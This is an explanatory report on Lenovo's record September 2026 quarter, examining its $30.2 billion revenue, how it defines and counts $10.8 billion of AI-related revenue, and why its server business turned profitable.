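# Lenovo's record quarter of July to September 2026 and its $10 billion AI business

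## Lenovo and the results it reported in November 2026

Lenovo Group, the world's largest maker of personal computers (PCs), published its results for July to September 2026 on 19 November. Revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $30.24 billion, a quarterly record for the company. Analysts had expected $27.6 billion on average, according to a Reuters figure in InternetUA's *Lenovo збільшила квартальну виручку на 48%* (2026), so revenue beat the forecast by about $2.6 billion, or nearly 10%. Lenovo classed $10.8 billion of the revenue as AI-related, a category that includes PCs and phones with an AI chip as well as AI servers and services. AI-related revenue grew 79% and made up 36% of the total, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Lenovo Turns a Loss in Fiscal Second Quarter* (2026).

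Lenovo publishes two profit figures, and this time one showed a loss and the other a profit. Under Hong Kong Financial Reporting Standards (HKFRS), the accounting rules the company follows, it lost $640 million, compared with a profit of $340 million a year earlier. On its own adjusted measure, which leaves out several items that management considers unrelated to current operations, it earned $1.36 billion. That was 166% more than a year earlier, according to 张 (2026) in *联想第二财季营收首破300亿美元，AI服务器储备订单扩大至800亿美元*. Most of the gap comes from a $1.9 billion non-cash charge on warrants, which are rights to buy Lenovo shares at a fixed price. Analysts had expected a reported loss of only $38 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Lenovo’s revenue jumps 48% to a record $30.2bn*, and the shares fell more than 5% after the announcement.

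The same accounts put revenue for the half-year from April to September at $57.18 billion and the reported loss at $1.25 billion. These figures appear in 联想控股's *本公司附属公司联想集团有限公司截至2026年9月30日止六个月之未经审核2026/27年财政年度中期综合业绩公布* (2026), a notice in which Lenovo's parent company, Legend Holdings, summarised the results for its own shareholders. The notice also gives Lenovo's gross margin, the share of revenue left after components, manufacturing and other direct costs. It was 16.0% in the September quarter, up from 15.4% a year earlier. Salaries, marketing, research, interest and tax come out of that 16%. A margin of this size is normal for a company that buys its processors, memory and screens from others, and it makes revenue alone a poor guide to earnings. Even on the adjusted measure, Lenovo kept only 4.5% of revenue as profit, which was a record for the company.

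### The company

Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Lenovo in Beijing in 1984, and for its first two decades it sold mainly in China. It is still based in Beijing but is incorporated in Hong Kong, where its shares trade under the code 992. American investors can also buy depositary receipts, which are certificates issued by a bank that holds the underlying shares. Lenovo keeps its accounts in US dollars, but Chinese news outlets often convert the figures to yuan. For this reason, 凤凰网's *联想集团Q2营收首破2000亿元，调整后净利润同比增长166%* (2026) led with a different milestone for the same quarter, Lenovo's first quarterly revenue above 200 billion yuan.

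Much of what Lenovo sells today comes from two businesses it bought from IBM. In 2005 it bought IBM's PC division, which brought it the ThinkPad laptop and business customers around the world. In 2014 it bought IBM's x86 server business. x86 is the processor design that Intel's and AMD's main chips share, and it is standard in PCs and ordinary servers. Lenovo also bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility from Google that year. PCs remained a much larger business than servers for the next decade, but the 2014 purchase gave Lenovo factories, engineers and corporate customers in the server market, which AI has since transformed. In the September quarter Lenovo shipped more x86 servers than any other company, with 16% of the world market, according to company figures reported by 凤凰网.

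### The financial year and the three groups

Lenovo's financial year runs from April to March, so July to September 2026 is the second quarter of its 2026/27 year, labelled Q2 FY2026/27 in Lenovo's documents. "September quarter" is a clearer name, because the second quarter ends in June for companies that follow the calendar year. Growth rates in Lenovo's results nearly always compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, since demand for PCs is seasonal and a comparison with the previous three months can mislead. Unlike the full-year accounts, the quarterly figures are unaudited.

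Lenovo divides its business into three groups. The largest is the Intelligent Devices Group (IDG, here the devices group), which sells PCs, tablets and Motorola phones. Many of its newer products contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the main chip that runs AI calculations, so the device can do tasks such as transcribing speech without sending them to a data centre.

Lenovo's Infrastructure Solutions Group (ISG) sells servers, storage and other data-centre equipment. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as hosting a website or keeping a bank's records. Some servers also carry graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were originally used to draw images and are now the chips most used to train and run AI models. Lenovo reports separately on two classes of ISG customer. Cloud service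 providers (CSPs) rent out computing from very large data centres and order in bulk. Enterprises and smaller businesses buy servers for their own use.

Both groups depend on DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a processor is working on. PCs, phones and servers all need it, so a shortage in one market soon spreads to the others. Memory had become much more expensive by the time of the results, and Dina cites a Bloomberg report that the cost was reducing Lenovo's margins.

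The third group, the Solutions and Services Group (SSG, the services group), sells support contracts, managed services and projects. In a managed service, Lenovo runs part of a customer's computing for a fee. In a project, it designs and installs a particular system. Managed services and projects together brought in 63% of the group's revenue in the September quarter, according to *Lenovo revenue hits record $30.2bn as AI business tops $10bn* (Kitson, 2026). The group also offers TruScale, under which customers pay for equipment as a service instead of buying it. Services are the smallest of the three businesses but have the highest operating margin, at 26%, against 9.6% for infrastructure and 7.1% for devices.

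| Group | Main products | Revenue, September quarter 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices (IDG) | PCs, phones, tablets | $17.4 billion | 15% |
| Infrastructure (ISG) | Servers, storage, other data-centre equipment | $11.3 billion | 178% |
| Services (SSG) | Support, managed services, projects | $3.1 billion | 20% |
| Lenovo as a whole | | $30.2 billion | 48% |

The three groups' revenues add up to $31.8 billion, about $1.6 billion more than Lenovo's total revenue, because the groups also sell to one another. Suppose the infrastructure group sells servers worth $10 million to the services group, which includes them in a $12 million contract with a hospital. The two groups record $22 million of revenue, but only $12 million comes from outside the company. Lenovo removes the internal $10 million from its consolidated accounts, a step accountants call elimination.

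Lenovo's *FY2026/27 First Quarter Results Announcement*, which covers April to June 2026, reports combined revenue of $28,499 million for the three groups. Eliminations of $1,556 million reduced this to $26,943 million. The groups' operating profits added up to $2,684 million. Lenovo deducted $602 million in eliminations from that, then subtracted head-office costs and other items that it does not assign to any group. A group's profit is therefore useful for judging how that group is doing, but the three profit figures do not add up to what the company earned.

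With that caution, the group figures show a rapid shift away from devices. The growth rates imply that a year earlier devices brought in about $15.1 billion, infrastructure $4.1 billion and services $2.6 billion. (These are calculations from published figures, before eliminations.) On that basis, devices fell from about 70% of the groups' combined revenue to 55%, while infrastructure rose from 19% to 36%. Infrastructure accounted for some $7.2 billion of the combined increase of about $10 billion. Infrastructure and services together earned 61% of the three groups' operating profit, up 28 percentage points from a year before, according to 凤凰网.

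### Revenue quarter by quarter

A single growth rate of 48% does not show when the change began. For that one needs the earlier quarters.

| Quarter | Lenovo's label | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Q1 2025/26 | $18.8 billion | 22% |
| July–September 2025 | Q2 2025/26 | $20.5 billion | 15% |
| October–December 2025 | Q3 2025/26 | $22.2 billion | 18% |
| January–March 2026 | Q4 2025/26 | $21.6 billion (calculated) | about 27% (calculated) |
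| April–June 2026 | Q1 2026/27 | $26.9 billion | 43% |
| July–September 2026 | Q2 2026/27 | $30.2 billion | 48% |

Most of these numbers come from Lenovo. The growth rates for the first three quarters are in its *FY2025/26 First Quarter Results Announcement* and its press releases for the next two quarters (Lenovo, 2025; Lenovo, 2026). The January to March figure is calculated from the full-year revenue of $83,075 million in Lenovo's *2025/26 Annual Report*. Subtracting $39,282 million for the first half and $22.2 billion for the December quarter leaves about $21.6 billion.

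Revenue of $21.6 billion in January to March 2026 was roughly 27% higher than a year earlier. That rate is an estimate based on Lenovo's 2024/25 revenue of $69,077 million and the growth rates it published for the other three quarters, which together put revenue for January to March 2025 at about $17 billion. Because the published rates are whole percentages, the true figure could be two or three points higher or lower.

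Growth ran between 15% and 22% for most of 2025, picked up in the first months of 2026 and then jumped. Revenue usually dips in January to March, but in 2026 it fell only about 3% from the previous quarter, compared with roughly 9% a year earlier (both calculated from the revenue column). The largest increase came between the March and June quarters of 2026, when revenue rose by more than $5 billion, or about 25%.

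Lenovo grew for different reasons in its two fastest quarters. In April to June 2026, devices and infrastructure both contributed heavily. Lenovo reported that devices revenue rose 27% and infrastructure revenue 98%, which works out to increases of $3.6 billion and $4.2 billion from a year earlier. In July to September, devices growth slowed to 15%, and Lenovo sold fewer PCs than a year earlier, at higher prices. Overall revenue still grew faster because infrastructure growth rose from 98% to 178%. The infrastructure group supplied about $2.8 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in Lenovo's revenue between the two quarters.

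Lenovo's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $101 billion, calculated by taking revenue for the year to March 2026, subtracting the first half of that year, and adding the newly reported half-year to September 2026. Annual revenue has therefore grown by nearly 50% in eighteen months, from the $69 billion given in the annual report for the year to March 2025.

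## What Lenovo counts as AI revenue

Hong Kong's accounting rules have no category for AI, so Lenovo compiles its AI-related revenue by a definition of its own. Lenovo gave that definition in a footnote to the results it filed in August 2026. AI-related revenue is the sum of:

- AI devices, meaning PCs and smartphones equipped with an NPU;
- AI servers, meaning mainstream servers with GPUs added and servers built to hold four or eight GPUs;
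- AI services, meaning services that enable customers to "build, scale & manage AI".

Lenovo had used the same wording in its May 2026 investor slides, *4Q & FY25/26 Earnings Announcement* (2026). Its November 2025 slides, *Q2FY26 Earnings Announcement* (2025), listed AI PCs, AI smartphones, AI servers and AI services but gave no technical criteria. For the November 2026 results, Dina lists the same components as the August footnote.

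The numbers also suggest that the definition did not change. AI revenue grew 79% to $10.8 billion, which implies about $6.0 billion a year earlier. At the time, Lenovo put it at 30% of $20.5 billion, or about $6.1 billion, and rounding accounts for the difference. If Lenovo had widened the definition and recalculated the older quarter, the older figure would have risen. This comparison would not reveal a change applied only to the new quarter, but Dina's list gives no sign of one.

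Lenovo counts sales of a device or server as AI revenue if the machine contains a particular chip, regardless of how the customer uses it. A $1,200 laptop with an NPU adds the full $1,200 to AI revenue, even if the owner only uses it for email. A server without the required chip adds nothing, even if the customer buys it to store training data or to run the databases that an AI system searches.

The boundary of AI revenue can be odd. Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026) report in *联想集团(0992.HK)FY27Q2业绩点评报告* that Lenovo has finished a first round of tests on a rack of 256 Nvidia Vera processors, which are CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run most software. Nvidia markets them for AI data centres, but a rack without GPUs would not qualify as an AI server under the footnote's wording. Tablets do not appear in the definition either, although many have NPUs and Lenovo's tablet revenue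 grew 65% in the September quarter, according to 凤凰网.

Services are harder to classify because they can't be identified by a chip. If Lenovo's engineers install GPU servers and ordinary servers under one contract, Lenovo has to decide how much of the fee counts as AI revenue, and the footnote gives no rule for splitting it.

### AI's share of revenue since 2024

Lenovo usually publishes AI revenue as a percentage of the total, so most of the dollar amounts below are calculations.

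| Quarter | Total revenue | AI share | AI-related revenue | Everything else (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | $17.9 billion | about 17% | $3.0 billion (calculated) | $14.8 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $20.5 billion | 30% | $6.0 billion (calculated) | $14.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $21.6 billion | 38% | $8.2 billion (calculated) | $13.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $26.9 billion | 35% | $9.3 billion | $17.6 billion |
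| July–September 2026 | $30.2 billion | 36% | $10.8 billion | $19.4 billion |

The 2024 percentage comes from Lenovo's statement a year later that the share had risen 13 points to 30%. 杨 (2026) reports the company's figure of $9.3 billion for April to June 2026 in *联想集团2026/27财年第一财季业绩披露*.

AI's share of revenue reached 38% in the first three months of 2026 and then fell to 35%. AI revenue grew by about $1.1 billion between the two quarters, but other revenue grew by about $4.2 billion. A falling share is therefore poor evidence about demand for AI products, as is a rising share when other sales are weak.

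Between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, AI-related revenue rose by about $4.8 billion. That was about half of the $9.8 billion increase in total revenue, based on the exact totals that 联想控股 published. Lenovo's other revenue grew about 35%, faster than total revenue grew in any quarter of 2025.

Between the September quarters of 2024 and 2025, by contrast, AI revenue roughly doubled, adding about $3 billion. Total revenue rose by only $2.6 billion, so sales outside the AI category fell by about $0.4 billion.

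Lenovo's figures for devices explain most of this. In its November 2025 results, Lenovo reported that AI devices made up 36% of the devices group's revenue, up 17 percentage points in a year. That means AI device revenue rose from about $2.6 billion to $5.4 billion, while revenue from the group's other products fell from about $10.9 billion to $9.7 billion. Lenovo sold more devices overall, but much of the growth in AI revenue came from PCs and phones with an NPU replacing models without one.

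### How much came from GPU servers

Lenovo's GPU server revenue grew more than 300% in the September quarter, according to 付 and 王 and to InternetUA, which drew on the company's report. This means the revenue more than quadrupled, so Dina's description that it "more than tripled" is true but understates the increase.

The growth rate is enough to set an upper limit on GPU server revenue. Call that revenue G. If it at least quadrupled, it was no more than G/4 a year earlier, when total AI revenue was $6.0 billion. AI devices and services must then have brought in at least $6.0 billion minus G/4. Now assume that devices and services together did not shrink over the year. GPU servers can have brought in no more than what remains of the $10.8 billion:

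G ≤ 10.8 − (6.0 − G/4)

Solving this gives a maximum of $6.4 billion for GPU servers, which leaves at least $4.4 billion for devices and services. (These are calculations, and they depend on the fourfold growth and on the assumption about devices and services.)

The actual figure was probably much lower. If AI devices brought in $5.4 billion in the September quarter of 2025, only $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion of that quarter's AI revenue came from GPU servers and AI services combined. AI PC revenue has since grown 48%, according to 凤凰网. If AI phones grew at the same rate, AI devices brought in about $8.0 billion in the September quarter of 2026, and GPU servers and AI services together brought in about $2.8 billion. If phones made up a quarter of the 2025 device revenue and did not grow, servers and services would have brought in about $3.4 billion.

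This estimate assumes the 36% is a share of the devices group's entire revenue. If Lenovo meant a narrower base, such as PCs and phones without accessories, AI devices brought in less and GPU servers more. The estimate also does not adjust for sales between Lenovo's groups. Even so, GPU server revenue was probably closer to $3 billion than to the $6.4 billion maximum.

PCs and phones made up most of the $10.8 billion in AI revenue and roughly half of its growth. Much of the growth in Lenovo's server business does not appear in AI revenue. The infrastructure group's revenue rose by about $7 billion from a year earlier. Even if GPU servers had accounted for the whole $4.8 billion increase in AI revenue, more than $2 billion of the group's growth would have come from other equipment. On the lower estimate, storage and servers without GPUs brought in about $8 billion, nearly twice the entire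 group's revenue a year earlier.

### AI PCs

A laptop without an NPU can still run AI calculations on its CPU or GPU, but an NPU does some of them with less power, which saves battery. NPUs are typically used to blur the background of a video call and to run small language models offline.

Lenovo's AI revenue figure includes any PC with an NPU, and the company's footnote sets no minimum speed for the NPU. Microsoft's Copilot+ PC label, by contrast, requires an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second. Lenovo also uses a narrower category in China, the "5-feature AI PC", which made up 30% of its notebook shipments there in the September quarter of 2025.

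AI PCs made up 33% of Lenovo's PC shipments in the September quarter of 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. The number shipped rose 121%, and revenue from AI PCs grew by more than 100%. A year later, revenue growth had slowed to 48%, still a large increase for a quarter in which Lenovo's total PC shipments fell 22.4%, according to 张. Higher prices contributed to the revenue growth.

Lenovo had 25.2% of the world's AI PC shipments in the September quarter of 2026. A year earlier it claimed 31.1%, but only of AI PCs running Windows, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

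Slower growth is to be expected as NPUs become standard. Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple all build them into their main laptop chips, so people replacing old laptops increasingly get one without asking for it. By the estimate above, AI devices made up about 46% of the devices group's revenue in the September quarter of 2026, up from 36% a year earlier and 19% the year before that. Once nearly every PC and phone Lenovo sells has an NPU, AI device sales will grow only as fast as device sales overall.

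There is some evidence on whether people use the AI functions. Lenovo installs an AI assistant called Tianxi on devices it sells in China; the international version is Qira. On average, about 43% of Tianxi's PC users were active each week in the September quarter, 凤凰网 reports. That is substantial use for preinstalled software. The figure does not measure use of the NPU, because other programs can also use the NPU and Tianxi may do some of its work in a data centre.

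### The services group

AI services belong mainly to the services group. The group's operating profit rose 40% in the September quarter to $801 million, according to 付 and 王. Profit grew twice as fast as revenue, so the operating margin widened from 22.3% to 26%. Services earned about a quarter of the three groups' combined operating profit on about a tenth of their combined revenue (both shares are calculated).

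Services have higher profit margins partly because they involve fewer bought-in components. Their income is also steadier. Customers often pay in advance for several years of support, and Lenovo records the money as deferred revenue until it has done the work. In September 2025 it held $3.6 billion of deferred revenue, 17% more than a year earlier.

Lenovo sells AI services in several forms, including TruScale, a pay-as-you-go programme for office devices and data-centre equipment. Its regular fee makes a customer's AI spending easier to predict. In its results for the last three months of 2025, Lenovo attributed TruScale's faster growth to GPU and AI work. TruScale revenue more than doubled in the September quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网, but the company's growth figures do not include the starting amount.

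AI Factory is a package for customers that want to run AI on their own equipment. It combines servers with cooling, software and installation, and Lenovo advertises a working system in about 90 days. One large AI cloud company bought the infrastructure, cooling and deployment services together. Such a contract includes both AI servers and AI services, so how much revenue falls in each category depends partly on how Lenovo divides the price.

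The AI Library is a catalogue of more than 60 applications that Lenovo has built and can adapt for new customers. They include an automated call centre, software for warehouses, and a six-legged inspection robot that works at more than 50 power and water sites. For the 2026 football World Cup, Lenovo built FIFA AI Pro, which analysed match data for all 48 teams. The commercial reason for the library is that reusing an application should cost less than writing one for each customer.

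AI services are still a small business compared with AI devices. 凤凰网 reports that AI services doubled their share of the services group's revenue in a year. The group's revenue grew 20%, so AI services revenue must have grown about 140%. A year earlier, AI services and GPU servers together brought in an estimated $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion. Even if all of that came from services, 140% growth would put AI services revenue at no more than $1.7 billion in the September quarter of 2026. The actual figure must be lower, because Lenovo was already selling GPU servers in 2025.

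### Is it a useful measure?

Counting by hardware is defensible because Lenovo knows which chips it puts in a machine but can only guess how a customer will use it. A measure based on use would need surveys or estimates and would be easier to manipulate. Lenovo has also used the same published definition since at least May 2026, so its figures for recent quarters are comparable.

Lenovo's strategy gives it another reason to count devices as AI revenue. Liu Jun, who runs its business in China, wants 80% of tokens to come eventually from people's devices and local computers, and only 20% from the cloud, according to 李 (2026), in *订单储备环比增长近六成，利润引擎换挡在即*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. AI agents could encourage this shift. 刘 (2026), in *AI服务器储备订单达5300亿元，联想第一大业务要换了？*, points out that an agent running partly on a computer its owner has already bought costs less than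 one that always uses the cloud. Agent software such as OpenClaw has already raised demand for some devices. If this continues, the NPU, now a standard part of a PC, will become a reason to buy one.

So far, the measure mixes sales that AI caused with sales that would have happened anyway. A cloud company buys an eight-GPU server to run AI, but a school replacing its old laptops may get NPUs only because the new models have them. Lenovo counts both at full price, so purchases like the school's can make AI revenue grow even in a year when PC sales are flat. Lenovo also excludes ordinary servers, although some of them are in data centres only because of AI. The total therefore probably overstates AI's effect on the devices group and understates its effect on the infrastructure group.

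Other hardware companies count AI sales more narrowly. Dell, which also sells both PCs and servers, reported orders, shipments and backlog in its 2025 results for what it calls AI-optimised servers, and did not include its AI PCs in those figures. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which does not make PCs, reported on "AI systems", which are also data-centre equipment. Comparing Lenovo's $10.8 billion with either company's AI sales would therefore overstate Lenovo's relative size. The nearest equivalent is Lenovo's GPU server revenue, which was probably less than a third of the $10.8 billion.

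## How the server business grew and became profitable

Before 2026, Lenovo's infrastructure group had lost money for four quarters in a row, according to 李. 凤凰网's *巨亏6.4亿美元的科技巨头，股价却突然暴涨超7%* (2026) reports that the group had an operating loss of $32 million in the September quarter of 2025. A year later, it made an operating profit of $1,091 million, about $135 million less than the much larger devices group.

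| Quarter | Infrastructure revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $4.1 billion | –$32 million | –0.8% |
| January–March 2026 | $5.6 billion (calculated) | $202 million | 3.6% |
| April–June 2026 | $8.5 billion | $777 million | 9.1% |
| July–September 2026 | $11.3 billion | $1,091 million | 9.6% |

Lenovo (2026) reports the $202 million profit, and the revenue beside it is that profit divided by the 3.6% margin. Most of the margin improvement had come by June. In the September quarter, revenue rose by another third, but the margin rose only half a percentage point.

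### How a server maker earns money on an AI server

Most of the price of an AI server goes to chips that the server maker buys from other companies. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, puts the average price of a GPU server at nearly $170,200 in April to June 2026, compared with about $13,000 for a server without GPUs or similar chips. Much of the difference goes to Nvidia and memory makers.

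A sale begins with the design, when the customer works out how many GPUs it needs and how much power and cooling its building can supply. In the newest systems, Nvidia has settled many of the other details because it designs the whole rack (a cabinet of connected servers) as a single machine. Server makers that follow the same design make similar products, so it is hard for any of them to charge more. A maker can earn more when it designs the circuit boards, power supply or cooling itself.

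The maker then buys the GPUs, processors and memory, and mostly passes the cost of the GPUs on to the customer. For illustration, suppose a rack sells for $4 million, the parts cost $3.6 million, and assembly, testing and delivery cost $250,000. The maker keeps $150,000, or 3.8% of the price. If the cost of the GPUs rises by $400,000 and the maker raises its price by the same amount, revenue rises 10%, but profit stays at $150,000 and the margin falls to 3.4%.

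A server maker can gain or lose money on the memory itself, since the price may change between the day it buys the chips and the day it sells the server. During a shortage, customers in a hurry will also pay more to a maker that has enough memory to deliver.

Assembly takes skilled labour and a suitable factory, but several large contract manufacturers can do it, and competition between them keeps the fee low. Makers can also sell liquid cooling. A rack of 72 GPUs can use more than 100 kilowatts, which produces more heat than fans can remove in practice, so pipes carry liquid to metal plates on the chips. Lenovo's own system, Neptune, is in its sixth generation. Lenovo developed the technology for supercomputers, which had the same heat problem years earlier. Yang Yuanqing, Lenovo's chairman and chief executive, said in November that data centres could hardly run GPUs without liquid cooling,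 李 reports.

Engineers then test the finished rack under a heavy load to find leaks, loose cables and faulty chips before it leaves the factory. Customers pay for the reliability and the time saved, because a rack worth millions of dollars earns nothing while someone looks for a bad connection.

Lenovo then delivers the rack and, if the customer wants, installs and maintains it. Its services group does much of that work and records the fees, so the infrastructure group's 9.6% margin excludes some of what Lenovo earns from AI server customers.

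Lenovo may pay for parts months before the customer pays for the server, and it has to finance the gap. Interest on that borrowing is deducted after operating profit is calculated, so a server contract can look more profitable in the group's operating margin than it is. Some newer cloud companies pay in advance, which removes the problem.

Lenovo does not publish its profit for each step. But its own contributions are design, cooling, testing and reliable supply, and it has little control over the price of the most expensive parts. A server maker can therefore add billions of dollars in GPU sales without adding much profit.

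### Cloud providers and ordinary companies

The largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, order servers by the thousand and often specify the design themselves. Many buy directly from original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build hardware for others to use or sell. Stolarski and colleagues found that direct sales by ODMs made up 53.9% of world server revenue in April to June 2026, down from 60.6% a year earlier. Branded makers such as Dell and Lenovo have been taking some of this business.

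Lenovo competes for these customers with a model it calls ODM+. It designs servers to a cloud provider's requirements, as an ODM would, and makes many of them in its own plants instead of relying entirely on contractors. When cloud computing first took off, some of Lenovo's traditional competitors gave up custom work for cloud providers because they decided it was too different from their existing business. Lenovo kept doing it, but made little profit from it for years.

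Owning the plants lets Lenovo move scarce parts between products, change production quickly, and keep the manufacturing margin that a contractor would otherwise take. Lenovo also has to pay for the buildings and staff when orders are low, so owning plants works best when demand is growing fast, as it is now.

Lenovo calls its other line of business "Enterprise & SMB" (SMB stands for small and medium-sized businesses). Its customers include banks, hospitals, universities and manufacturers, which usually order fewer machines at a time and choose standard models, often through a reseller. Lenovo has been simplifying this business by offering combinations of hardware and software that it has already tested together. Ashley Gorakhpurwalla, who runs the infrastructure group, told analysts in August that more of its sales now needed almost no manual handling, according to Lenovo's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings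 Call Transcript* (2026).

In the September quarter, revenue from cloud providers rose nearly 170% and revenue from companies about 200%, 凤凰网 reports. Those two rates and the group's overall growth of 177.6% are enough to estimate how large each line is. Companies must have supplied about a quarter of revenue a year earlier, because only a split close to that gives the overall rate. On that basis, cloud revenue grew from about $3.1 billion to $8.3 billion, and company revenue from about $1.0 billion to $3.1 billion. (These are calculations, and rounding in the published growth rates could move the split by several points.)

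The bigger change was among cloud customers, where Lenovo's "AI Cloud" and "Scale Cloud" business grew more than 22-fold. Its revenue a year earlier could have been at most about $0.4 billion, calculated by assuming that it now makes up all cloud revenue. IDC sees the same trend across the market, with specialised AI cloud companies buying more of the servers that once went to a handful of hyperscalers.

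### Nvidia racks and the North Carolina site

Lenovo's main AI products for cloud providers are racks built around Nvidia's chips. The GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors so closely that software can treat the GPUs almost as one. Its successor, Vera Rubin, uses newer versions of both chips.

Lenovo reported in its filing for April to June 2026 that it was increasing GB300 deployments and preparing its Vera Rubin racks for sale. On the August call, Gorakhpurwalla described tests and pilot projects for Vera Rubin and expected it to be a "generational leap". Neither statement suggests that Vera Rubin contributed much to the profit recovery, which was well under way by then.

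In one completed project, Lenovo delivered a system with more than 7,000 GPUs to an AI cloud provider. That would fill about 97 racks at 72 GPUs per rack, though Lenovo did not say which racks it used.

Lenovo has also expanded its manufacturing site in North Carolina. Winston Cheng, the chief financial officer, said in August that the site added "meaningful new server manufacturing capacity" for hyperscalers and companies, but neither he nor the August filing gave an output figure. The location makes sense because the United States accounted for 67.4% of world server revenue in April to June, according to Stolarski and colleagues, and liquid-cooled racks are heavy and awkward to ship. A nearby factory also makes it easier for a customer with a data centre in Virginia to inspect a rack or send one back for repair.

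### Growth in ordinary servers

The infrastructure group's revenue grew by more than all of Lenovo's AI-related revenue, so part of the growth must have come from ordinary equipment. 李 reports that Yang said in August that AI was "still the smaller part" of the infrastructure business and that traditional computing had contributed most in the June quarter.

GPU servers grew quickly in the September quarter, though from a small base. For the June quarter, Lenovo reported only that AI server revenue had at least doubled in international markets, excluding the effect of its GPU sales in China a year earlier. Growth would have been lower with those sales included, but the August filing does not give that figure.

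Lenovo's clearest evidence of growth in ordinary servers is its 16% share of x86 shipments, up six percentage points in a year. On 19 November, it said it ranked first in that market and second for servers of all kinds. 凤凰网 and *Lenovo meldet Rekordquartal* (Fryba, 2026) both attribute the x86 ranking to Lenovo without naming a research firm as the source. In August, Yang had said the company was second in x86 servers, but not whether he meant by shipments or revenue.

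A ranking by shipments counts a $13,000 server and a $170,000 server equally. By revenue, IDC placed Lenovo third in the overall server market in April to June, with 5.1%, behind Dell at 13.4% and Supermicro at 6.1%. The x86 figures also leave out Nvidia's GB300 racks, because their Grace processors use an Arm design. Non-x86 servers made up 44.8% of world server revenue in that quarter. Lenovo's lead, if other sources confirm it, is in conventional servers and is weak evidence of its position in the most expensive AI systems.

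The market share does help with another question, which is how much the group sold besides GPU servers. Going from 10% to 16% of shipments means selling 60% more servers even in a market that isn't growing. In April to June, world shipments of servers without GPUs or similar chips rose 16.7%, and their average price rose 33.5%. If the same rates applied to Lenovo's September quarter, its revenue from ordinary equipment would have grown about 2.5 times:

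1.6 × 1.167 × 1.335 ≈ 2.5

GPU servers brought in no more than about $0.7 billion a year earlier, which leaves at least $3.4 billion for everything else the group sold. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives about $8.5 billion. This calculation is rough because it applies growth rates for the whole market from the previous quarter and assumes that storage grew as fast as servers. Still, the result is close to the roughly $8 billion left after subtracting the earlier estimate of GPU server revenue, which used different data, from the group's total.

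By the same calculation, Lenovo's extra shipments would have raised ordinary equipment revenue from $3.4 billion to about $6.3 billion if prices had stayed the same. The remaining growth, about $2 billion, would have come from higher prices.

### Why the margin rose

Scale partly explains the server business's profit. A server business has to pay engineers and salespeople whether it sells $4 billion or $11 billion of equipment in a quarter, so the cost per server falls as sales grow. Lenovo credits "greater revenue scale and efficiency gains" for the whole company's higher adjusted margins in April to June.

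But scale can't easily account for all of the rise in profit. Between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, the infrastructure group's profit rose by $1,123 million on $7.2 billion of extra revenue, or about 16 cents for each extra dollar. For scale alone to produce that, each extra dollar of sales would have had to leave 16 cents after parts and manufacturing, with no increase in spending on staff, research or marketing. Lenovo as a whole, including its profitable services, also averages 16 cents after parts and manufacturing. The company raised research spending by 36.8%, and some of that went to AI infrastructure.

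Lenovo's August accounts allow a more direct test, but only for the company as a whole. Its adjusted operating margin rose 2.3 percentage points in the June quarter, from 3.4% to 5.7%. Gross margin rose 1.8 points, while operating expenses, excluding warrants and other non-cash items, fell from 11.4% of revenue to 10.9%. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the improvement came from earning more on each product and a quarter from spreading overheads across more sales. The filing attributes the rise in gross margin mainly to the infrastructure group.

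The restructuring in late 2025 probably mattered less. The timing fits, since Lenovo left one-time charges for October to December out of its adjusted profit and the infrastructure group became profitable the next quarter. But even if the restructuring saved $400 million a year, a generous assumption, that is $100 million a quarter, less than a tenth of the $1,123 million improvement in quarterly profit. Employee costs for the whole company also rose by $211 million in the June quarter, partly because Lenovo had more staff. The restructuring may have removed unprofitable work and made later growth cheaper, but Lenovo gave no figure for the savings in its August filing.

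A shift in the mix of customers probably added little to the group's margin. Companies buying a few servers have less bargaining power than a hyperscaler, so selling more to them could raise profits. But when an analyst asked about this on the August call, Gorakhpurwalla said "the growth was the story, not the mix". Revenue from both kinds of customer had nearly doubled. The September figures support him. By the estimate above, companies' share of the group's revenue rose only from about 25% to 27% in a year. Even if sales to companies earned a margin 20 points higher than sales to cloud providers, that shift would have added just 0.4 points to the group's margin.

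The mix of customers within each line may have mattered more. Lenovo's sales to smaller AI cloud companies grew enormously, and these companies probably have less power than the hyperscalers to push prices down. Lenovo does not publish profit by type of customer, so outsiders cannot measure the effect.

That leaves the price of ordinary servers and of the memory inside them. Suppose a hypothetical server sells for $10,000 and its parts cost $8,700, including $2,000 of memory. The memory's price then rises to $5,000, and the maker raises the server's price to $13,000. If the maker buys memory at the new price, its gross profit is still $1,300, but its gross margin falls from 13% to 10%. If it already has memory that it bought for $2,000, it makes $4,300, a margin of 33%. The extra profit lasts until the cheaper memory runs out.

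Lenovo probably gained in this way. Yang told analysts that the company had foreseen the shortages and could raise prices quickly when parts became more expensive. Its stock of parts and finished goods was worth $20.6 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $8.6 billion a year earlier, though part of the increase reflects higher prices and much of the stock may be for other products. If Lenovo kept a quarter of the estimated $2 billion in price increases on ordinary equipment, it gained about $0.5 billion, nearly half of the group's quarterly profit.

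Cheng's comments in August suggest a limit to that gain. According to 李, he said Lenovo's agreements with memory suppliers guaranteed the amount it would receive but not the price. Only memory it had already bought could protect it from rising costs. Lenovo's August filing does not mention a profit from older stock, and neither Yang nor Gorakhpurwalla described one on the call. Older stock is a plausible explanation and may be an important one, but the filing supports only the broader point that the infrastructure group earned more on what it sold.

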